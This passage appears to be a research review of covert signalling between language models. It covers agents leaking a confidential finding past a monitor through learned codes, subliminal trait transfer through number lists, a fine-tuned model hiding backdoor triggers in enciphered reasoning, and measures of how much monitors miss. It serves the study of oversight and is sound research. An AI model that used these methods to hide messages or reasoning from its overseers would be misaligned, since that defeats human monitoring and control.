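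| Opus | 128 | 59 | 36.9% | 46% |
| Luna | 151 | 35 | 21.9% | 23% |
| Sonnet | 16 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |

Sonnet's 3.8% is far below chance because nearly all of its messages failed to get through. Sol recovered six of the 16 that got through, and guessing would have recovered about four, so the sample is too small to tell whether Sol could read them. In the first game, which had no monitor, Sol recovered Sonnet's choices at a rate well above chance. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the two models' habits don't match.

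By contrast, most of Luna's messages arrived, but Sol recovered the finding from them no more often than it would have by guessing. Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra may have crossed a capability threshold that Luna has not. But the recovery rate would be the same if Luna had obeyed the instruction to keep the finding confidential, so the rate doesn't show whether Luna was unable to pass on the finding or declined to.

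Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. In one of those, it used a recognizable code. A receiver with no memory of the game still identified 13 of the 16 findings, so the pair's success in that game depended little on a private understanding between the two agents.

The most useful comparison is between Sol and Terra as senders to Sol. Terra is a lower-cost model in Sol's family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). With Terra as sender, the pair scored only 2.5 points less than two copies of Sol, and the 95% margin on that difference is roughly ±5 points, given how much the games varied. There is no sign here that the sender has to be a copy of the receiver, although both scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference. Luna's result shows that belonging to the same family isn't enough for a high score.

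### Shared weights and shared history

The researchers also gave the final messages to a Sol receiver with some or all of its history removed.

| Sender | No history | Last eight rounds | All 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 26.2% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Terra | 26.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

Without any history, a fresh copy of Sol read another Sol's messages barely better than by guessing, and no better than it read Terra's, even though the two Sols had identical weights. Eight rounds of history gave the receiver almost everything it needed to read the messages, whether Sol or Terra had written them.

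Copies may still share habits, since a sender may have moved away from its usual ones during the game. But accuracy was also near chance before the first round, when the sender had no reason yet to change them.

The average can also hide differences between games. In three other games between copies of Sol, a receiver without its history identified 0, 1 and 11 of 16 findings. Guessing would identify about four on average, and none only about 1% of the time. A receiver without its history may therefore start with definite ideas about what a message means, which happen to fit the code in one game and contradict it in another.

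In two other studies, Dineen and colleagues tested whether a history from a different game between the same two models helps the receiver. It should help if identical weights largely determine which code a pair settles on. In the sentence-choice game with Sonnet as sender, Sol scored 33.2% (95% interval 25.6% to 41.5%) with another game's history and 24.9% with none, so such a history may help a little. In an earlier free-writing study between two copies of Sol, where the sender had permission to signal, the receiver scored 19.6% with another game's history and 25.0% with none. The same two models evidently settle on different codes in different games, so a receiver needs the history of the same game to read the code.

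In 20 sentence-choice games between copies of Sol, accuracy depended on both agents' histories. It was 94.7% when both kept their histories, 38.8% when the researchers repeatedly erased the sender's, and 24.7% when they repeatedly erased the receiver's. The 38.8% was mostly due to the sender's consistency on one of the four values. With no history, the sender chose the same summary for that value on 79 of 80 checks, so the receiver could learn what that summary meant.

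The same pair can also perform very differently in similar tasks. When the sender had permission to signal, all seven games between copies of Sol met the researchers' standard for a working channel, which required at least 75% accuracy and a sharp drop under each control. In an early version of the confidential task, only two of 20 games did. The tasks also differed in the public report, the monitor and the sender's feedback, so permission may not explain the difference in results. A same-model score from one study would not be comparable with a cross-model score from the other.

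How agents record their history can matter nearly as much. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played a similar game for 200 rounds. The sender used three-letter strings to identify one of four objects, and both agents saw the right answer after each round. With 27 possible strings, accuracy over the last 50 rounds was 83% if both agents could consult a public table of what had worked, 66% if each saw only the last 20 rounds, and 46% if each also kept a list of notes plus a general reminder. The researchers attribute the poor results with lists to outdated and conflicting entries. There were only three runs of each kind, but a spread of 37 percentage points is large for pairs with identical weights. A fair comparison between same-model and cross-model pairs would give all agents the same kind of memory.

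### What copies of Sol expect before they play

Dineen and colleagues measured agreement before any interaction by asking separate copies of Sol to match the values 1 to 4 with four sentences. This time they explained the game and told the copies to choose what a partner would most likely choose. They used four sets of sentences, about weather, times of day, compass directions and inspection results.

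They then had a program send the sentences to a fresh copy of Sol. In half of the games the program used the matching that Sol tended to favor, and in the other half it used a conflicting one. The last two columns give the receiver's accuracy before it had any feedback.

| Sentences | Agreement between separate copies | Favored matching | Conflicting matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
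| Times of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

The inspection sentences are the four summaries from the first game, in which a Sol receiver without a history scored no better than chance. Copies of Sol can agree on them 65% of the time, but only when someone asks them to coordinate. Even then, agreement on the inspection sentences disappeared once the instructions described a repeated game with a fixed sender, and agreement on the compass directions fell to 59%. Deployed copies that are not told to coordinate may get little benefit from habits that a laboratory test brings out.

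These habits are also probably not unique to Sol, the only model the researchers tested in this part of the study. Sol ordered the weather from clear skies to a thunderstorm and the times of day from dawn to midnight, and most people would probably do the same. Its favored order for the inspection sentences is alphabetical. Claude or Gemini might well make the same choices, and agreement on weather would then be 100% for a cross-model pair too. The 100% figure is therefore an upper limit on what a shared habit could contribute, and the same-model advantage could still be zero.

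The conflicting matchings suggest what would happen if two models had opposite habits. With the weather sentences, the difference between the favored and conflicting matchings is 100 points before the first round. Averaged over the first four rounds, the receiver scored 95.7% with the favored matching and 34.2% with the conflicting one, a difference of about 61 points. By round eight, feedback had corrected the mismatch. The measured difference would therefore be large in a one-shot test but absent in a study that tested its pairs only after 24 rounds.

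The receiver's wrong expectations also slowed it down, and it would have done better with none. The smarter of the two simple programs averaged 48.3% over the same early rounds, compared with Sol's 34.2%.

Feedback takes much longer to correct a mismatch when the pair has more messages to learn. The researchers repeated the test with sets of 16 and 64 sentences, running four games at each size, and created the mismatch by shifting the natural order by half the set.

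| Sentences | Natural order, before play | Natural order, after 24 rounds | Shifted order, before play | Shifted order, after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91% | 100% | 3% | 69% |
| 64 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 3% |

In the game with 64 sentences, the receiver saw only 24 of them, and one success or failure reveals little when there are 64 possible values. Sol also failed to work out the shift and apply it to sentences it hadn't seen. On 12 final checks with new sentences, it was always right with the natural order and never with the shifted one. Shared habits could therefore matter for a long time in real conversations, where the possible messages far outnumber the rounds.

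Copies of Sol also did well when the sender wrote its own sentences. In eight games, the sender conveyed one of 16 values by describing the weather and the time of day. Before any interaction, its copy recovered 59% of the values, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Accuracy reached 100% after 24 rounds with feedback but ended at 37.5% without it. That apparent decline may not be real, because only four games were played without feedback and their results varied widely. As with the supplied sentences, nobody has tried a different model as the receiver.

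### Partners with different habits

Two other studies did compare similar and different partners. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and three other models that can process images. The sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures, and each separately invented a covert language for describing them. The sender then described one picture in its language, and the receiver had to identify it without feedback. Same-model pairs consistently did better than mixed pairs. Two copies of GPT-4o identified up to 71% of flags and 60% of photographs, about 30 percentage points more on average than the best mixed pairs.

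Some of that lead must come from skill, because GPT-4o was also the best model when the agents used plain language. But as in Ding and colleagues' cipher game, skill alone can't easily explain why the mixed pairs did consistently worse. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's language, the gap narrowed and sometimes reversed. When Mistral's small model Pixtral was the sender, a Qwen receiver identified 81% of photographs and a Pixtral receiver identified 72%. This fits Tailor and colleagues' study, where the choice of receiver mattered little once both models had a clear rule.

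Carmeli and colleagues tested pairs without feedback, whereas in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) the partners could adjust to each other over several rounds. Pairs of people and pairs of AI models both developed shared names for things, but mixed pairs of a person and a model failed to. The AI pairs did poorly in the first block of rounds and improved later, so they did not start with a finished code. The researchers suggest that the models may interpret words similarly because they have the same architecture, training data and prompt. If so, similar habits would help a pair both start out in agreement and learn. However, a person and a language model differ far more than two different language models do, so the result can't be used to estimate a same-model advantage.

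The cipher game is closer to this report's subject. Its agents had a shared key, unlike those of Dineen and colleagues. Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 95% after 20 rounds of feedback, but mixed pairs still trailed in the runs without Python. Feedback can evidently close the gap between mixed and same-model pairs in some games but only narrow it in others.

### Paraphrasing the messages

If a receiver depends on recognizing how its copy words things, it should perform worse when every message is rewritten. Dineen and colleagues tested this in the security game by having another instance of Sol paraphrase each message, seeing only the message and the public report.

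They first rewrote the final messages of the ten games between copies of Sol, after the agents had built their codes. Recovery fell from 158 of 160 findings to 72, or 45%. The paraphraser sometimes changed the facts as well as the wording. For example, it changed logs that were available into logs that someone was already reviewing. The researchers judged that 28 of the rewrites preserved the facts. The receiver identified 12 of the 28 findings from these rewrites, compared with all 28 from the original messages.

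In three new games, the researchers rewrote every message from the first round on and compared the results with those of three games that had the same sequence of findings but no rewriting.

| Game | Without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing | With paraphrasing, receiver's history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 2 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

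All three pairs still learned to communicate when the sender's messages were rewritten, though more slowly and less reliably. The sender had a record of its own wording and the receiver had only the rewritten version, so the history they shared was the sequence of successes and failures. The receiver could learn what the rewritten messages meant without seeing the originals.

However, the paraphraser was the same model as both agents and may have preserved distinctions that Sol tends to notice. A paraphraser from another developer might erase more or fewer of these distinctions. The changed facts could also have carried some of the information. Only 10 of the 48 final messages in these games kept the facts intact in both versions. The receiver got nine of these 10 right, compared with two when it had no history, but it also got six right when it saw a standard reply that was the same for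 every finding. With so few messages, it is hard to say how much the wording alone conveyed.

### The missing receivers

In the security game, only the sender changes, so the scores can't show whether Sol reads its copy's messages better than another model would. Terra's result suggests that a different sender can do nearly as well, but testing for a same-model advantage between Sol and Terra also requires games in which Terra reads messages from Sol and from its own copy. Those two pairings would take 20 more games. The researchers should compare the pairings in the early rounds as well as at the end, because two pairs that both finish near 100% may have learned at very different speeds.

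A test that reused the existing games would take less work. The receiver's history is ordinary text, so researchers could give it to Terra, Claude or Gemini together with the final messages. This would take 160 readings for each new receiver and sender. If the other models did as well as Sol, a copy would offer no advantage in reading an established code, although it might still build one faster. Testing that would require new games, because a sender adapts to its partner as they play and its messages might have developed differently with another receiver.

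All the scores also come from a few artificial tasks, and in the two main games the payload is only one of four options. The scores may be out of date for the strongest models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest and most capable model in the study. These newer models may be better at learning from a partner's record, and a receiver that learns quickly has less need to share the sender's habits.

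## Signals that pass only between models with the same starting weights

Two copies of Sol needed a shared history to read each other's messages, and their identical weights helped little. Identical weights matter far more in subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues named in work posted in 2025. They found that a language model can pass a preference, such as a love of owls, to another model through lists of numbers, but generally only if both models start from the same weights. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

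### Owls in the numbers

The experiment uses the same model as teacher and student. The researchers tell the teacher to love owls and have it continue thousands of short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and ask it 50 differently worded questions about its favorite animal.

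The share of answers that named the owl rose from 12% to over 60% when GPT-4.1 nano was both sender and receiver. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that models even picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence.

The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student were different models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other. These two reportedly began from the same initial weights, which fits the explanation that transfer depends on shared starting weights.

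"Starting weights" can mean the random weights from which a model's pretraining begins or the pretrained weights from which any later fine-tuning begins. A teacher and student fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share both.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared start helps. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core, which takes four steps:

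1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ.
2. This move also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, by about JΔ. Here J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student takes one small training step to match those outputs. The step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.
4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's move is therefore proportional to Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|², which can't be negative.

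The student's weights thus move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's, unless the teacher's change left its outputs unchanged. If the teacher took a small training step that improved it at some task, the student's step should also improve it at that task, or at least not make it worse, regardless of which unrelated inputs were used.

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is their sum. The teacher raises the first weight by 1 and the second by 2, so its output rises by 3. A student with the same starting weights moves toward this output by raising both weights equally, and the overlap between its change and the teacher's is 3×1 + 3×2 = 9. Another student starts from different weights, and its output rises with the first weight but falls with the second. It raises its output by increasing the first weight and decreasing the second, so the overlap is 3×1 − 3×2 = −3.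 Its output gets closer to the teacher's, but its weights move against the direction of the teacher's change.

The theorem assumes a single small step by each model and a student that matches the teacher's outputs directly. Real training takes many steps, and Zhang and Chen note that nothing guarantees the later ones stay aligned. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, and it doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher only received an instruction and its weights did not change.

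### The image classifier

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the test with 100 random seeds. The network has 13 outputs, one for each of the ten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same weights and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise.

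The student never trained on a digit, but it recognized 55.3% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers, so training the student to match three outputs changes those layers in ways that help the other ten.

The student's updates had an average similarity of only 0.0075, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the updates that would have improved its digit recognition. Over many steps, this small overlap was enough to improve its accuracy. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the three outputs just as well as before.

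In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test and found that the student learned to recognize digits only if it shared the teacher's initial weights. Zhang and Chen found that shared initial weights helped less when training had moved the teacher too far from them.

### Why a number can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that also covers teachers with unchanged weights. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the model talk about cats and, because of quirks of that particular model, also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same quirks can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of cats. In another model,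 a shift toward cats would change the numbers differently.

Blank and colleagues tested this on ten traits with a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Applying each model's own shift for a trait made that model better at predicting its own numbers. But applying OLMo's shift to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made a model's quirks stronger by adding random noise to its weights, then used the same altered copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the signal was not carried by meaningful associations, such as a link between cats and the number nine, because the noise should have weakened such a signal.

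### Tests between model families

Later studies mostly agree that the effect is much weaker between different models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a preference can pass between different base models, but only weakly.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. Training on these answers raised a Qwen student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron went from 9.8% to 9.5%, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it the task directly.

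This comparison keeps the teacher fixed and changes the student, so it doesn't rule out that Nemotron is worse at picking up such signals, even from its own copies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models from two groups, Pythia and OLMo, as both teachers and students, and varied what the two had in common. A student counted as a clear success if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from unbiased teachers. The last column shows the successful students' median gain over their matched controls, in percentage points.

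| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
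| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect also crosses between different models, even between Pythia and OLMo, far more often than expected by chance. But it is usually small, and the medians include only the minority of cross-model students that beat every control. Outliers included a gain of 61.1 points between two Pythia models that differed in both respects. The strongest cross-model results with Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

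Sharing the initial random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, where students that shared only those weights did no better than students that did not share them. Being the same finished model mattered most by far in both groups. A shared random start is therefore neither necessary for transfer nor enough to make it strong.

Tang and colleagues also compared versions of one model saved at different points in its first training run. Some were better teachers than students. Numbers from one early version of Pythia affected later versions more than they affected a copy of it, so the best receiver was again not always a copy. In most cases, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close together the two versions were, predicted the transfer very well. When the scores multiply like this, the earlier formula for the same-model advantage can be misleading.

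### When the signal has meaning

In *Covert influence between language models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) use "covert influence" for the broader phenomenon in which a student model picks up a teacher's bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to a human or AI reader. They found that the bias transfers more strongly when the student is trained on the examples that the teacher's biasing instruction makes most likely.

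Some forms of covert influence cross between model families more easily. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues passed on preferences, such as a liking for a particular country, through answers to ordinary requests, after removing answers that seemed to refer to the object of the preference. Follow-up studies by other researchers attribute the transfer between families to faint traces of meaning left in the text, which AI judges and people can often find by reading. Feng and colleagues, who describe these studies, say their own results are consistent with this explanation. Any model that knows the language could learn from such traces without sharing the sender's starting weights.

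Another test by Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from numbers. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a related test of several kinds of pairs showed no consistent advantage for same-model pairs. But these probabilities include those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, some transfer remained between copies of the same model after the animal names were removed, but almost none remained from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

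### Same weights, different results

Even a student that starts from the teacher's weights may not pick up the signal. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on the same 25,800 lists. A student trained by updating all its weights named the cat in 3% of its answers, while one trained with a rank-1 adapter, which allows only very restricted changes, named it in 87%. Both methods worked with 500,000 lists. A failed transfer between two model families may therefore partly reflect the training method or the amount of data.

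Whether a student shows its teacher's preference can also depend on the student's instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with instructions saying that the student was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, the student named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers. With the same weights but instructions saying that it was Qwen, it did so in about 1%.

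Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of adapters like the one above, but Feng's and Tang's groups have since refuted this by producing the effect without such adapters. Nief's group also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe report rates of almost 100% with a version of that model, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a signal is absent.

### A student is not a reader

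In all of these experiments, the receiver trains on the data, which changes its weights. The receivers in the message-passing tests only read a text, and their weights stay fixed. The theorem is about the direction of a training step, so it doesn't predict that a copy of the model that wrote the numbers could tell from reading them that the model loves owls.

The available evidence suggests that a model couldn't detect the teacher's trait just by reading the data. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait with an AI judge and by showing a model the data as examples in its context, and both methods failed. Hadley and Gultepe also tested data from teachers whose internal activity they had shifted directly. The updates that training on this data would cause in an unbiased copy correlated with the teacher's bias, but they found no such correlation in the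 copy's internal activity as it processed the data.

Each message also carries very little information. Researchers typically train the student on at least 10,000 lists of up to ten numbers to shift a single preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia. So much of the signal was a slight change in how often certain numbers appeared, which nobody could reliably detect in one list of ten. In OLMo only 5% to 36% remained, so more of its signal must depend on order or context.

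The teacher is told to love owls and asked to continue a list. It has no instruction to send the student a message and no indication that another model will train on the result, so subliminal learning doesn't show that a model can control these faint signals well enough to send a chosen payload.

High same-model scores in the tests by Tailor's and Dineen's groups can't come from subliminal learning during the test, because no weights changed. The effect could matter in studies that train their agents, such as Mathew and colleagues' study. If a receiver trains on messages from a sender with the same starting weights, it might pick up the sender's habits along with the code, and a same-model advantage could grow during training. SPY Lab's fine-tuned key test showed that training on a habit can be enough to make messages unreadable to other models. Researchers could check for this effect by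 training a receiver from another model family on the same messages, tuning the training settings separately for each receiver.

Subliminal learning also shows that text can carry model-specific information that other readers miss. A copy of the model that wrote the text might be able to use some of this information without training. Researchers could test this directly by putting a large batch of a teacher's lists into the context of a copy and of several other models, then asking each which of ten animals the teacher had been told to love. If the copy scored above chance (10%) and the others didn't, that would be the first sign that identical weights let a model read such signals as well as learn from them.

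## What changes when the monitor is a different model or knows more

If a text can carry information that only some models pick up, the choice of monitor matters as much as the choice of receiver. Studies of hidden messages tend to vary the monitor's identity, its capability and the information it is given all at once. For example, the inspector in Shirnin and Kudelya's word game was an older model than the players, came from a different developer than most of them, and had no information about the game. Any of these differences may explain why a signal got past it.

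### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure hidden content by comparing how much a message helps a receiver with how much it helps a monitor. Each attempts the same task, first without the message and then with it. If the message helps the receiver more, it contains something the monitor misses. The monitor, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the encoding rule.

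Let X be the task, Y its correct answer and Z the message, and let U be the highest average score that a reader can achieve. The reader's gain from the message is

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(monitor)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalized gap, 1 − I(monitor) / I(receiver). When positive, it is the share of the receiver's gain that the monitor can't get.

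Suppose the payload is one of four options, so the receiver and the monitor each score 25% without the message. With it, the receiver scores 85% and the monitor 40%. Their gains are 60 and 15 points, so the gap is 45 points and the normalized gap is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. If a better monitor scores 70% on the same message, the normalized gap falls to 0.25. If the first monitor stays and a worse receiver scores 55% on that message, the normalized gap is 0.5.

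The scores from earlier experiments show how much the result can depend on what the monitor knows. In the security game between copies of Sol, a third copy with no history would leave a normalized gap of 0.98 as a monitor, even though it has the receiver's exact weights. With the last eight rounds in its context, it would leave a gap of only 0.04.

In Tailor and colleagues' study, by contrast, all readers had the same information, and the results depended on the model. If we assume that no reader could guess the phrases without the texts, the gap on pattern A texts with Gemini as receiver is 99 points for a Claude monitor, 87 for a GPT monitor and zero for another Gemini. With GPT as receiver and Gemini as monitor, the gap is −87 points.

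Older methods compare a suspicious text with a sample of texts known to contain no hidden message, and nobody has such a sample of model reasoning. Anwar and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by using a task with a known answer, but it can detect only payloads that help with that task.

They also prove that a gap can be zero because the test leaves out something the receiver will have later. Suppose the correct answer is yes or no, and the payload only reveals whether that answer matches the result of a coin toss. The payload doesn't help the receiver until it sees the toss, when it can work out the answer. Interaction history can play the same role as the toss. An auditor who tested the Sol receiver without its history would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that the messages were harmless.

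### Three versions of one model

In most of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning and then read it back, so the sender and receiver were the same model. One task was to track which side of a coin was up after a series of flips. They trained three versions of a small Qwen model on this task. One version reasoned in plain words, one learned a code word for each side of the coin, and one learned two code words for each side. Each version then monitored the other two.

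| Sender and receiver | Monitor | Receiver's gain | Monitor's gain | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain | 52 points | 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Four code words | Four code words | 52 points | About 52 points | About 0 |
| Two code words | Plain | 50 points | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Two code words | Two code words | 50 points | About 50 points | About 0 |

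(The gains of 4 and 15 points are calculated from the published gaps.)

All three versions started from the same weights, but the plain version still recovered almost nothing from the version with four code words. A monitor closely related to the sender can therefore fail badly once the sender has learned a code in training.

The number of unknown code words doesn't explain the gaps. The monitors in the second and fourth rows are both missing two code words, but the gaps are 0.29 and 0.70. A monitor that knows half of a code may be able to guess the rest, whereas one that has never used code words has to work out that there is a code. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a monitor's strength has to be measured and can't be inferred from the overlap between codes.

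The readers also had to answer immediately, without reasoning. When the researchers made two untrained Qwen monitors think for longer about the text with two code words, the gap shrank as the thinking budget grew, and the monitors worked out the code more often. The models and the information they had stayed the same across budgets. A message can therefore seem much better hidden than it is if the monitor has to answer without reasoning.

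It is less clear what information the monitors had. The prompt for reading the reasoning includes a line describing its style, and for coded reasoning that line names the code words. If the plain version's prompt included this line, that version had the code words but lacked practice with the code.

### Weak monitors and public codes

The gap can be positive even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a number that is either 0 or 1 with random noise added. A receiver that picks the nearer value is right about 69% of the time, and a monitor that always answers 1 is right half of the time, so the gap is 19 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several monitors of different ability, because a gap that persists with the strongest ones is better evidence of hidden content.

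A weak monitor can also make the gap too small. In another test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read its own reasoning, and the monitor read the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. When the monitor was the same model, the normalized gap rose from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them. With a much smaller Qwen monitor, the gap was negative when few words were enciphered. The smaller model was worse at solving the problems alone, so it gained more from reading the larger model's reasoning.

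What the monitor is asked also matters. When the cipher left the numbers in math problems readable, monitors could still use the reasoning to find the answer, and the gap stayed near zero. But they increasingly missed remarks about being tested that the researchers had planted in the same reasoning.

In a test with loan applications, the researchers trained a Qwen model to summarize each application in a tone that reflected the decision it should lead to. The untrained model served as the monitor. With the summary, the trained receiver and the monitor both predicted about 88% of the decisions. The summary raised the receiver's score by 11 points and the monitor's by about 22, because training had already made the receiver better at predicting decisions without a summary. The normalized gap was −1 even though both models scored equally well with the summaries, so the raw scores are worth reporting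 along with the gap.

Anwar and colleagues call this code public because it relies on an association that probably all language models share. That seems likely for tone, but their only monitor was the model from which the receiver had been trained, so an association peculiar to Qwen would have given the same result. They would have needed a monitor from another model family to tell a public code from one private to a family. They also note that in the study on which they based this task, a model trained for longer switched to a code that its untrained version decoded less well.

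### Four monitors on the same texts

One of their experiments comes close to changing only the monitor. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a letter cipher while it solved programming problems and planted in each solution a backdoor triggered by a secret input. The fine-tuned model and four monitors not trained on the cipher then each tried to find this input in the enciphered reasoning. The table gives the normalized gap for each monitor.

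| Enciphered training examples | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 6,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The two GPT-4.1 monitors decoded far more than the newer GPT-5 models did, and with 3,000 to 5,000 examples they did nearly as well as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the sender's family may share tendencies with the sender that help them decode its cipher.

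They also offer a less interesting explanation, which I would expect a skeptic to prefer: GPT-5 often returned an empty answer.

Rewording the prompt to make clear that the task was decoding didn't stop the refusals, so the researchers suspect that GPT-5's safety training makes it decline text that looks enciphered. Refusals alone could produce a gap of this size. If GPT-5 left half of the texts unanswered and matched GPT-4.1 on the rest, its normalized gap with 3,000 examples would be 1 − 0.90/2 = 0.55, which is more than the 0.48 in the table.

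The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is more informative, because refusals don't seem to have been a problem for either. The sender was trained from GPT-4.1, not GPT-4.1 mini. With 3,000 and 4,000 examples, the two are within 0.02 of each other, so having the sender's original weights made little difference. GPT-4.1 is ahead by about 0.1 with more examples, but it is also the more capable model.

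The cipher also left numbers unchanged, and in the paper's example the secret input consists mostly of numbers. The researchers excluded texts in which the secret appeared word for word, but a monitor might still have inferred the secret from the numbers without decoding the text.

A second sender would help separate the effect of the monitor's family from the effect of its skill. Researchers could fine-tune a model from another family on the same cipher, give both senders' texts to monitors from both families, and apply the earlier formula for the same-model advantage with monitors in place of receivers. They should report empty answers separately. An operator could treat an empty answer as an alarm, since a monitor that declines a text because it looks enciphered has detected the encoding.

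### Noticing a message without reading it

Tailor and colleagues measured whether a monitor finds a text suspicious, which doesn't require it to recover the payload. Their monitor received only the everyday request and the answer, and rated the answer from 0 (completely normal) to 10 (obviously suspicious). They compared these ratings with ratings of ordinary answers by the same model to the same requests.

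They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen text with a payload higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a monitor gives ratings of 2, 5 and 8 to three texts with payloads, and 1 and 5 to two ordinary texts. The text with the payload is rated higher in four of the six pairs and tied in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

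For Gemini's texts under the binary rule, the AUC was 0.98 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.99) for pattern A and 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) for pattern B. It was between 0.93 and 1.00 for the other four kinds of pattern. Tailor and colleagues warn that the texts with patterns A and B answered different mixes of requests and were compared with different ordinary answers. The lower AUC for pattern B therefore doesn't establish that the pattern itself is less conspicuous.

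Pattern A shows that a same-model pair can have a code that other models can't read but that still makes a monitor suspicious. Claude and GPT recovered few or none of the payloads even when they had the encoding rule, yet a monitor without the rule nearly always rated the texts as more suspicious than ordinary ones.

A monitor with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when payloads are rare. If it flags 95% of texts with payloads and 5% of ordinary ones, and one text in 1,000 has a payload, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct.

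The description of this test doesn't name the monitor's model. In a separate test with six models and eight encoding rules, each model rated its own texts. The AUC was below 0.5 in eight of the 48 combinations, with a low of 0.22, meaning the model tended to rate its texts with payloads as less suspicious than its ordinary answers. All eight involved Claude, GPT or Gemini. In one, GPT gave its texts with payloads an average rating of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for its ordinary answers.

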